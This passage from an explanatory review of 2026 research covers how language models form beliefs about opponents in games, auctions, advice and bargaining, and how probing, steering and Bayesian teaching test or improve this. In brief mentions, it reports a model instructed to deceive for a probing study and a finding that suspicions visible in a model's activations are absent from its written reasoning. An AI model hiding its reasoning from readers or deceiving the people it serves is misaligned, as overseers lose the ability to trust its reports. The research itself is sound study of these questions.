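Sobotka and colleagues compared changes in decoded beliefs with the required changes, using the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation between the two. Early in the matrix games, Llama's internal updates were about the right size and correlated strongly with the required changes. By round 10, the coefficient had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and The Chameleon, this happened by the third turn. The updates also became too small, so the models increasingly underreacted to new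 evidence. Stated beliefs were less coherent from the start and also became less coherent over time.

One possible explanation is that the models track the opponent's average behaviour instead of accumulating evidence. If an opponent has played A once in two rounds, another A raises its average rate of A from 50% to 67%. If it has played A ten times in 20 rounds, another A raises the rate only to 52%. A model that compared this rate with the two candidate strategies would react less and less to each new move. It could still identify the right type, but it would not become as confident as the evidence warranted. Smaller updates would also lower the correlation if measurement noise stayed the same.

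The decline in the other two games is harder to interpret. The prompt gives the likelihoods in the matrix games, but in poker the researchers obtained them by prompting the opponent's model for the probability that it would make the same move with each possible card. The benchmark therefore assumes that a player has the opponent's exact betting probabilities for every card, which were not available to the models.

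In round 15 of the matrix games, a probe learned to decode the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's activations much faster than the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and end and badly in the middle. They didn't test this strategy against the models, and a move that is hard to decode may still influence the model's choice.

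### Does the model use the decoded belief?

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) showed that the features a probe reads may overlap little with those a model uses. They instructed Gemma 2 9B, a small model, to give deceptive answers about whether statements were true, and broke its activations down into thousands of features. Of the 100 features most aligned with a truth probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists reversed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features aligned only with the probe reversed about 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%.

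Sobotka and colleagues therefore also used steering, pushing the model's activations towards a different belief about the opponent. They then compared its choices with the ones it made when that belief was true. In the matrix games, steering brought the choices closer to those in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the figure was close to 50%. It was also about 50% in The Chameleon, where they again had no trained probe. The decoded beliefs thus somewhat influenced play in the matrix games, but not reliably.

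This test may underestimate the influence of beliefs, because the steering directions were the probes' weights. Suppose one activation rises both when an opponent is aggressive and when the prompt is long, and another rises only when the prompt is long. The best probe for aggression subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the effect of length. But steering along that direction also lowers the second activation, as if the prompt had become shorter. The average difference in activations between games with aggressive and passive opponents would be a better steering direction, because in this example it involves only the first activation.

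Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the average difference than the best direction for probing was. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so we don't know how much better steering would work for beliefs about opponents.

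Steering was much more successful in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which involved no other players. Six open models with up to 9 billion parameters read sequences of 20,000 letters, generated by processes whose hidden state changed over time. Linear probes recovered the correct posterior over these states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers replaced this belief with another, the models' next-letter predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

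Several differences could explain the contrast. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predicted well and gave them far more evidence than a short game provides. They also chose their steering directions by measuring how activations changed with the correct belief, which is closer to the average-difference method. Their models only had to predict, while a player also has to compare payoffs. Weak steering in games could therefore come from either a poor choice of direction or difficulty in turning predictions into decisions.

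### What better use of beliefs would earn

Sobotka and colleagues also measured the gap between belief and action without changing any activations. In the matrix games, they used the probe to decode the opponent's strategy, calculated the best response to the decoded strategy, and compared that response's expected payoff with that of the model's choices.

The best response would have earned more than Llama did in about 95% of games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34.4. A best response to its decoded belief would have scored about 97.5, closing 96.2% of the gap between Llama's score and 100.

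The 95% figure includes very small gains. The researchers scored a model by the probabilities it gave to each action, so a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would still count as improvable. Llama's low overall score is more informative, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used only each model's most likely action. The prompt also warned that players might adapt their strategies, although the opponent never did. A model that accounted for that possibility might have had reason not to choose the action with the highest immediate payoff.

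The raw-data predictor recovered the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so counting the opponent's moves would probably have supported nearly the same payoff as using the probe. The result is good evidence that the models played badly given the information available to them, but weaker evidence that they had formed accurate beliefs and failed to act on them.

Llama played badly partly because it favored the action called A, regardless of its beliefs. It often gave the best response to its decoded belief a probability above 90% when that action was called A, but a lower and widely varying probability when it was called B. The preference persisted when the researchers listed B first, so it was for the letter rather than the position. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt made the choices more balanced but did not consistently improve payoffs.

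The models could also play well without identifying the opponent's type. When the prompt in the type test gave only the types' payoffs, Llama chose the best response in 94% of games and Qwen in 86%, even though their activations revealed the type less accurately than in the simplest version of the test. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves.

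This was the only condition in which the types differed in what they wanted and the model had to work out how each would behave. A player could do well using past moves alone because the opponent kept the same strategy. Knowing what the opponent wanted would also let a player predict its behaviour if the rules changed, which counting moves would not. The study's evidence of internal beliefs is therefore weakest in the case closest to the investor's problem.

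### Models that reason before they act

The probes in this study read activations from models that had to name an action immediately. Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning. They had no access to these models' activations, so they could measure only stated beliefs and choices.

Reasoning greatly improved the accuracy of stated beliefs in almost every test. When the opponent's strategy depended on the colour of the round, GPT-5.4 mini was less accurate, as the open models had been, but the two reasoning models were more accurate. Working through the steps in writing apparently allowed them to benefit from the extra evidence. The coherence of their updates still declined during a game, though more slowly, and they mostly lost the preference for a particular letter.

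GPT-5.4 mini showed little gap between belief and action in two-action games, where a best response to its own stated belief would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of games. With three actions, the share rose to 28.1%. The paper doesn't report this comparison for the two reasoning models. All three models are weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* followed the beliefs of a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, as it reasoned about a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and measured the probabilities it assigned to five kinds of opponent and to its own two actions. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model's belief typically settled 40% of the way through its reasoning, while its choice of action settled only near the end. Changes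 in belief also predicted later changes in action better than the reverse.

Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat, an opponent that starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move. The average probability the model gave to cooperation, the best action, fell from 0.71 before reasoning to 0.35 afterwards. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying the opponent, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning.

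Some of these errors may have been reasonable. Once the model defects, tit-for-tat defects in return, and both can keep defecting. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks the same as an opponent that always defects. A Bayesian who saw only those rounds could not tell them apart either, and would have to cooperate once to find out, at the risk of a lower payoff in that round.

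The researchers also used a method that translates activations into the words the model is disposed to produce. In one game against tit-for-tat, "exploit" and related words appeared in this readout 605 tokens before the model wrote about being exploited. In 73.9% of rounds across all the games, such words appeared in the readout but not in the written reasoning. The written reasoning may therefore omit suspicions that affect the model's choice. The researchers have not yet tested whether removing these concepts from the activations would make the model cooperate.

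## What choices in auctions, advice and bargaining imply about beliefs

Researchers can't read the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, and an agent that bids, advises or negotiates doesn't usually report its probabilities. Researchers can still infer the agent's beliefs from its choices, but only by assuming what its objective is and how it turns expected payoffs into a choice.

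### One choice, several explanations

An investor who stays out after seeing a guarantee may distrust the partner, be averse to losses, or have made a mistake. Economists call this an *identification problem* because different combinations of beliefs, aims and noise predict the same choice, so we can't tell from the choice alone which combination is right.

Observing more choices helps, but it may not be enough to identify the investor's belief. Suppose a researcher varies the possible loss and finds that the investor usually invests when it is below 2.67 and usually stays out when it is above. Random mistakes would make the switch less sharp but wouldn't move it. An investor who switches at 2.67 could believe the probability is 0.4 and weigh gains and losses equally, or believe the correct 0.57 and count losses double. The researcher could distinguish these explanations by offering bets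 on a fair coin, where the probability isn't in doubt, and measuring how heavily the investor weighs losses.

An agent can also have the right belief and fail to act on it. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small reasoning models a forecast from which they could calculate the best bid in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. The models still lost value, mostly after their written reasoning already contained the value of the best option. Anyone who inferred the models' beliefs from these bids would have wrongly concluded that the models had made a forecasting error.

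### Quantal response

Economists often model noise with *quantal response*, in which an agent chooses action a with probability

exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(a′))

Here U(a) is the expected payoff of the action given the agent's beliefs, the sum is over all available actions, and λ measures how sharply the agent responds to payoffs. If λ is 0, every action is equally likely, and as λ grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing a best response. Mistakes that lose more expected payoff are rarer, as in the model that Goeree and colleagues used to explain why information cascades break.

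Researchers can't recover both an investor's belief and λ from a single rate of investing. An investor with a belief of 0.57 invests 67% of the time if λ is 0.5, and so does an investor with a belief of 0.4 if λ is 1.79. Researchers therefore have to vary the payoffs or assume a value for either the belief or λ.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimates λ for language models in a bluffing game. Each player draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high, and the higher claim earns points. Players can challenge each other's claims, earning 4 points for catching a bluff and losing 2 for a false accusation. A challenge is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a bluff is above 1/3, the same threshold as in the investor's decision. In one equilibrium, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability,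 a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. A claim of 5 then comes from a real 5 twice as often as from a 1, so the probability of a bluff is exactly 1/3.

The estimates of λ, which is meant to measure how sharply a player responds to payoffs, ran from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. But a much simpler model, in which each language model bluffs at its own fixed rate, predicted choices outside the fitted data as well or better. The estimates also depend on things other than rationality. Doubling all the payoffs halves λ, and the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, affects choices in the same way as λ. The calculation also assumed that players start out expecting a challenge 40% of the time and revise this by a fixed formula, and it used payoffs from an earlier description of the game instead of the real ones.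 If a language model believed something else, the difference would have distorted its estimated λ.

Rewording the rules also changed some of the choices. When GPT-4o-mini had a low number, it bluffed 8% of the time under the original prompt and 65% to 67% of the time under two rewordings with the same payoffs. Claude Haiku's rate stayed near 59%. Only the original prompt used the word "bluff", which may explain some of the difference. An observer who inferred GPT-4o-mini's beliefs from its bluffing would have reached opposite conclusions depending on how the game was described.

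Kimi K2's replies were empty in 1,274 of 1,280 cases because of a limit on their length, and the program recorded each empty reply as a claim of 1. In the first version of their paper, Pechon-Elkins and Chun treated these claims as Kimi K2's strategy. They later found the error themselves and withdrew the result.

### Level-k models

Level-k models attribute mistakes to wrong beliefs about how deeply other players think, whereas quantal response attributes them to noise. Suppose option A pays you 4 if the other player goes left and 2 if they go right, while option B pays 1 if they go left and 3 if they go right. Against someone who chooses at random, A is worth 3 on average and B is worth 2, so a level-1 player picks A. But if the other player always does better by going right, a level-2 player foresees this and picks B. Choosing A is a best response only if the probability of left is at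 least 1/4, so it implies a mistaken belief about the other player, though the level-1 player may never have looked at the other player's payoffs.

A *quantal level-k* model estimates both how many steps a player reasons and how noisily they choose. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, fitted this kind of model to four open language models: Llama 3.1, gpt-oss and two versions of Qwen 2.5. Each language model played all 144 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Both players' payoffs were visible, so the only uncertainty was about the other player's move.

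The Qwen and Llama models scored near level 1, as did people who had played the same games, and the reasoning model gpt-oss scored 2.07. Ferraz and colleagues warn that this score describes gpt-oss's choices and doesn't show that it reasons two steps deep. A *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which players expect a mixture of lower levels, predicted new choices by gpt-oss slightly better. Games with two actions also make it hard to tell levels apart. If one action is better whatever the other player does, every level from 1 upwards chooses it, so Zhang and Sarkar built games in which each level makes a different choice.

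Ferraz and colleagues also probed the models' internal activations. The probes could decode which action the model's own payoffs favoured, but decoded the other player's incentive no better than chance. This fits the level-1 description of Qwen and Llama. It is weaker evidence about gpt-oss, because the researchers recorded that model's activations only after it had finished reasoning. The results also suggest that similar choices can come from different processes. The two versions of Qwen made almost identical choices, but once the real payoffs were taken into account, the internal signal of the model's own incentive helped predict the choice only in the instruction-tuned version.

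### Auctions

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares five models with people in auctions. The September 2026 version covers GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini and the small open model Llama 3 8B. All are much weaker than the best models at the end of 2026.

In some of the auctions, three bidders each knew what the prize was worth to them. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best bid is the bidder's full value. GPT-4o's bids were off by an average of 28% in the first-price auction, usually too high, and by 9% in the second-price auction, usually too low.

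Many beliefs and aims could explain the high bids. A bidder might expect rivals to bid high, or might accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. But neither gives a reason to bid below one's value in a second-price auction. Noise doesn't explain the low bids well either, because bidding slightly too low costs about as much as bidding slightly too high, and 81% of GPT-4o's clear errors were on the low side. (Among people, about 92% were on the high side.)

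Both results fit a simple habit of bidding 10% to 15% below value. Such a bid is too high in a first-price auction, where the right discount is a third, and too low in a second-price auction, where there should be no discount. In *Engineering Simplicity*, models' written plans for second-price auctions often describe such a habit. With a value of $34, GPT-4o planned to "bid just below my value to maximize my profit" and bid $33.90. Models gave other reasons for other low bids, such as avoiding a loss. Gemini, with a value of $17, called half its value "a good starting point" and bid $8.50. None of these plans requires a belief about the other bidders.

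GPT-5-mini made almost no errors when it was given its own value for the prize, with average deviations of 0.1% in the first-price auction and 0.2% in the second-price one. It may have memorized the formulas. In auctions where the price rises step by step, it wrote out the best strategy but never completed the bidding. When the prize was worth the same unknown amount to everyone, it deviated from the benchmark by 30% in first-price auctions and 15% in second-price ones, compared with 60% and 41% for GPT-4o.

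Shah and colleagues also varied the number of bidders in these common-value auctions, using only GPT-4o:

| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit, first-price | Winner's average profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 |

Losses that grow with the number of bidders are typical of the winner's curse, in which bidders overlook what winning implies about the prize's value. But GPT-4o seems to have made a more basic mistake. In the common-value setting that Shah and colleagues describe, the prize is worth between 20 and 29, with all values equally likely, and each bidder sees an estimate that can be wrong by up to 20 in either direction. An estimate of 38 is equally likely under every value from 20 to 29, so it gives the bidder no information about the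 prize, and the expected value remains 24.5. The same is true of any estimate between 9 and 40, which covers more than three-quarters of cases. Winning with an estimate of 38 against three rivals who bid in line with their own estimates lowers the expected value only slightly, to 23.9.

If the auctions in the table used these ranges, an average loss of 5.55 means that winners paid about 30 on average for a prize that could never be worth more than 29. Even a fully cursed bidder would not pay that much. But if every bidder bid 76% of their estimate, the winner would lose about 3.2 on average with four bidders and 5.5 with seven, close to the observed losses. GPT-4o may therefore have treated its estimate as the value and bid somewhat below it. That would mean it neglected the prior, and we couldn't tell from the bids whether it also neglected what it could infer from winning.

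A better test would change something that matters to a bidder only because of what it reveals. Cohen and Li discuss a version of the Avery and Kagel auction in which one of the two bidders is known to receive an extra 1 for winning. The prize's value to the other bidder doesn't change, but that bidder should become more cautious, because a rival who loses despite having an extra reason to bid high is likely to have a lower signal. A fully cursed bidder misses this and still bids their signal plus 2.5. A taste for winning or a habit of shading bids wouldn't produce this caution either, so greater caution would be fairly good evidence that the bidder had drawn the inference.

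GPT-4o did not correct its errors with experience in the auctions where it was given its own value. Over 15 rounds, it had access to its past results and everyone's earlier bids. In the first-price auction, its average error was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. A bidder whose only problem was a wrong belief about its rivals could have used this history to correct that belief.

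### Advice

An adviser chooses what to say. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to match the number. The sender wants the action to exceed the number by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal action. The message doesn't directly affect either player's loss, and the receiver can't check it, so economists call this *cheap talk*.

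Suppose the bias is 0.12. If the receiver believed the sender's report, the sender would add 0.12 to the truth. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.12, the sender would then want to add more, and so on. Exact reports therefore can't be credible in equilibrium, but vague ones can. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender says only whether the number is below or above 0.26. The receiver then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high".

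The sender has no reason to lie about whether their number is above or below 0.26. A sender whose number is exactly 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, halfway between 0.13 and 0.63, so they are indifferent between those two actions. They prefer 0.13 if their number is lower and 0.63 if it is higher. A third message can't be credible, because each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.48, and three such ranges would not fit between 0 and 1.

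*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as senders, with biases from 0 to 0.12. Four were reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3) and four were not (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B). The models typically reported the true number plus their bias instead of sending vague messages, so a sender with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.40 would report 0.52. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum.

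Anyone who knows the bias can subtract it, so these messages reveal nearly everything. On a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals the number fully), the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, while the most informative equilibrium allows 0.18. The average excludes Llama, which often broke the required format. Results were much the same whether prompts stressed the sender's payoff or honesty. In laboratory experiments, people also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium predicts, though they reveal less as the bias grows.

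Several beliefs would make these reports sensible. If the receiver takes every number literally, adding the bias gets the sender exactly the action it wants, which in level-k terms makes it a level-1 sender facing a naive receiver. But the receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure that learned from the data what each kind of message meant, so it could undo a constant shift, and adding 0.12 achieved nothing. A sender who foresaw this would have had no reason to add the bias or to leave it out. The models may also have had no belief about the receiver and simply named the action they preferred.

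The sender would have lost more by being vague. At a bias of 0.12, if the sender reveals the number, the procedure chooses it and the sender loses 0.12², or 0.0144. With the two vague messages, the sender loses 0.0496 on average. The equilibrium is stable only because a receiver who expects vague messages would not take a more precise one at face value. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models were honest against their own interest, or that they couldn't work out the equilibrium.

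When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, 20% to 99% of the reasoning models' messages gave a correct range, depending on the model and the bias. The other models' messages almost never did. When the researchers instead gave a number too high for any equilibrium, 9% to 35% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's messages still gave a range from the real equilibrium, compared with at most 2% for the other models. This suggests that Gemini was doing some of the calculation itself. GPT-5.5's good results with the correct number could therefore come from calculation or from fitting a familiar formula to whatever number it received.

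Models can also play the receiver. In *Verification Required* (2026), a GPT-5-mini receiver became more pessimistic as a Grok 4.1 sender's information became less credible. This is the expected direction, but it doesn't show that the receiver discounted the claims by the right amount.

### Bargaining

In a negotiation, each offer or refusal can reveal something about the other side. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models negotiate a supply contract. The buyer knows whether demand for the product is high (80 units on average) or low (40 units), while the seller considers the two equally likely. Each unit costs the seller 30 and retails for 60. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and most prompts stated that a later agreement is worth less.

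Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In that equilibrium, if the buyer makes the first offer, the offer reveals demand and the seller accepts. If the seller goes first, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. If the buyer rejects it, the seller infers that demand is low, and they agree in the second round. In equilibrium, agreement takes an average of 1.25 rounds across the experimental conditions.

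The study covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. They reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and achieved 95.4% of the best possible joint profit before the deduction for delay, but took 2.98 rounds on average. After the deduction, 66.2% was left, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

Some agreements lost money for one side, although the prompt told both sides to reject such deals. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations among the weakest model from each company, 0.6% among the middle tier, and none among the strongest (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max). GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen 2.5 14B (20.0%), the two models that didn't reason before answering, accounted for most of these deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the weakest tier but could reason, had a rate of 2.9%.

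These bad deals provide almost no evidence about the models' beliefs about each other, because they are failures of arithmetic or of following instructions. A seller who accepts 1,700 for 60 units loses 100 whatever the buyer's demand is. The buyer knows its own demand, so it can calculate its expected profit without learning anything about the seller. In 79% of the bad deals that Liang and Xu classified, the buyer had paid more than it could expect to earn from the goods, and in the rest the seller had sold below cost.

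Delay is harder to interpret. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly midway between the two levels of demand, which is one sign of poor strategic reasoning. An offer aimed at an average buyer is a poor way to find out which buyer the seller is facing. The sellers failed to seek information, but this doesn't show that they misread the information they received.

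The negotiations that buyers opened suggest that poor inference was not the main cause of delay. High-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average in their first offer and low-demand buyers for 41.6, so the first offer was usually informative. Yet these negotiations took 2.97 rounds, almost as many as the 2.99 when the seller went first. If uncertainty about demand caused most of the delay, a revealing first offer should have shortened the talks. The sellers may have missed the clue, or they may have understood it and kept haggling over the price.

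Bargaining for longer can be more profitable. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, talks lasted 2.46 rounds on average and the seller earned $931. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, they lasted 2.03 rounds and the seller earned $680. In the main set, the strongest models also took longer than the weakest, at 3.25 rounds against 2.75, and achieved more of the possible joint profit before the deduction for delay. Equilibrium play is based on both sides settling quickly, so it isn't necessarily the best response to a counterpart that expects several rounds of offers.

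The models also responded to the cost of waiting. When Liang and Xu removed that cost from the prompt and the payoffs, negotiations lengthened from an average of 3.39 rounds to 4.02. More reasoning effort shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations but did not significantly change the joint profit before the delay deduction or how the two sides split it. Some of the delay may therefore come from too little reasoning about the value of settling early.

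The division of profit is also hard to explain by beliefs alone. Buyers took 38% of the joint profit when GPT-5.2 negotiated with itself and 91% when Qwen3-Max did, although the prior and the payoffs were the same. In equilibrium, a very impatient buyer facing a patient seller gets about 13% of the profit, but such buyers got 40% on average. The prompt told each side exactly how patient the other was, so mistaken beliefs about patience can't explain this gap. The models may have favored a more equal split, or failed to work out how much bargaining power patience gives.

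Newer models can reach poor agreements even when they know the other side's value. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) scored price negotiations from 0 for no agreement to 1 for an equal split. Telling each side the other's exact value, instead of only whether a profitable deal existed, raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

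## Training and prompting models to update by Bayes' rule

In 2026, researchers tried to make language models update their beliefs better by training them on examples of good updating, stating a rule in the prompt, or having a separate procedure track the belief. The most detailed evidence comes from training models to imitate an ideal Bayesian.

### Bayesian teaching

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models act as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. A simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer. The user never describes their preferences, so the assistant has to infer them from these choices.

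For each of the four features, a user can strongly or weakly prefer high values, strongly or weakly prefer low values, or have no preference. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 possible types after excluding the user with no preference on any feature.

The ideal Bayesian starts by giving every type the same probability. Because users always choose the flight they like best, a choice has a likelihood of 1 for types that would make it and 0 for all others. Each update therefore rules out the types that would have chosen differently. After five rounds, the ideal Bayesian picked the user's favourite from new sets of three flights 81% of the time.

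Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from 2024, was right 37% of the time both after one round and after five, while guessing would give 33%. The best untrained model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45% to 58%, and people who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%. Neither prompting the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped much. All these models are far weaker than the best ones of December 2026.

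Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models, which means they trained them further on examples of the task. In one set of examples, the assistant always recommended the user's favourite flight, as if it already knew the user's preferences. In the other, the assistant made the ideal Bayesian's recommendations, which were often wrong, especially in early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

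| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the guesses, which Qiu and colleagues call *Bayesian teaching*, also made Gemma more sensitive to how much a choice reveals about the user's preferences. For example, if two flights differ only in price, choosing between them reveals a lot about the user's attitude to price. The untrained model showed no such sensitivity.

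### Why guesses teach better than answers

The correct answer depends on preferences that earlier rounds have not fully revealed. Suppose that after two rounds, 60% of the remaining types would choose flight A next, 30% flight B and 10% flight C, and that the ideal Bayesian recommends A. When a model is trained on correct answers, the answer is A in 60% of such examples and B or C in the rest, although nothing in the text distinguishes these cases. With three such examples, the chance that A is the answer in at least two is only 65%. When a model is trained on the Bayesian's guesses, the answer is always A, and it follows from evidence that is also in the model's input.

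With unlimited examples, a model trained on correct answers could learn all three percentages and recommend A too. But the same history rarely comes up twice, so the model has to find the pattern in noisy examples. Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage slightly differently. They suggest that the guesses teach a model to stay uncertain and keep revising. They also tested two other explanations and ruled them out.

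### Hotels, shopping and real people

The training also improved the models' accuracy on tasks they had not practised. Gemma's accuracy in recommending hotels was 37% without training, 53% after training on correct flight answers, and 66% after training on Bayesian guesses about flights. In a shopping task with real products, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL, its accuracy under the same three conditions was 54%, 61% and 73%. The shopping result is more useful because the possible preferences are too numerous and vague for anyone to program an ideal Bayesian. Qwen's shopping accuracy was 69% after training on Bayesian guesses and 66% after training on correct answers, a smaller difference than Gemma's. Models trained directly on the shopping task were more accurate than those trained on flights.

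Qiu and colleagues also tested the flight models on choices made by 500 people. The untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve as they saw more choices. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. This assumption is a good one for most people, but the simulated users were as likely to prefer high prices as low ones.

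The models trained on Bayesian guesses improved with each round and predicted people's choices better than the ideal Bayesian did. The ideal Bayesian assumes that people never make mistakes, but people sometimes chose flights that didn't fit the preferences they had stated. A single choice like that makes the ideal Bayesian assign zero probability to the person's true type, and no later evidence can raise it.

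### Whether the trained model has Bayesian beliefs

A model could learn to copy the recommendations without forming the beliefs behind them. In October 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for those beliefs in Qiu and colleagues' two trained versions of Gemma. They used four increasingly strict tests of whether the model acts like the ideal Bayesian, represents its beliefs, uses them to choose, and correctly computes the choice from them.

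| Test | Measure | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Agreement with the ideal choice | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Represents | Divergence of decoded from ideal beliefs (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Uses | Correct response to an inserted belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Computes | Agreement when a formula chooses from the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

In the first test, when the model trained on guesses disagreed with the ideal Bayesian, it gave the Bayesian's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. The corresponding figures for the model trained on answers were 48% and 26%.

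For the second test, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to decode the model's belief about each preference before the final recommendation. A uniform belief over the possible preferences would have had a divergence of about 0.65. The same probes recovered very little from the untrained model, so the probes were not computing the preferences themselves.

The third test checked whether the model relied on this belief. The researchers partly replaced its activations with average activations from conversations in which the ideal Bayesian was most confident of a particular preference, such as one for low prices. A model that uses its belief should change its recommendation when the ideal Bayesian would, and otherwise keep it. The score weights both cases equally, so a model unaffected by the replacement would get 0.5. The model trained on guesses scored well above 0.5, and the other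 model scored barely above it. But the researchers used the model trained on guesses to choose which layers and tokens to alter, so the test may underestimate how much the other model uses its beliefs.

In the fourth test, a program used the decoded beliefs to choose the flight with the highest expected value. This raised agreement with the ideal choice by 0.09 for the model trained on answers, but by only 0.02 for the model trained on guesses. The model trained on answers therefore didn't fully use its information about the user. Bayesian teaching mostly closed this belief-action gap. The remaining errors of the model trained on guesses came mainly from inaccurate beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that this model passes the first two tests and partly passes the last two.

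Some gap seems to have remained between the models' stated beliefs and their recommendations. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and computed recommendations from the ratings. Even after training, these were generally more accurate than the recommendations the models gave directly.

The trained model also doesn't seem to update one round at a time, as the ideal Bayesian does. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by restricting the flow of information inside the model. Agreement with the ideal fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model could only pass a running belief from each round to the next, and to 0.68 when it could only gather the evidence from all rounds at once.

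### Users with nothing to hide

The user in the flight task gains nothing by misleading the assistant, so they choose the flight they like best. The likelihood of each choice given their preferences therefore stays fixed. In a signalling game, the likelihood of each signal given the sender's type depends on the sender's strategy.

Suppose the assistant works for an airline that raises fares for travellers who don't mind paying more. Half of all travellers do mind, and they always choose the cheap flight. The other half would rather take a faster, more expensive flight, but two-thirds of them choose the cheap one to keep their future fares low. After a cheap choice, the probability that the traveller minds high prices is

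0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.6

The rule that Qiu and colleagues taught, which crosses out every type that would have liked another flight better, gives a probability of 1.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested users who behave unpredictably. When three of a user's choices were random, even the ideal Bayesian's accuracy fell from 81% to 42%. Unlike random choices, though, the choices of travellers who hide their taste for speed all push the assistant towards the same false conclusion. Success with predictable or unpredictable flight users therefore doesn't show that a model can update on a counterpart who is managing the impression they give.

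Bayesian teaching might still work in such cases if the teacher knew the counterpart's strategy, but that strategy may change. If airlines started using assistants that weren't misled when travellers chose cheap flights strategically, travellers would have less reason to do so, and the training examples would be out of date.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

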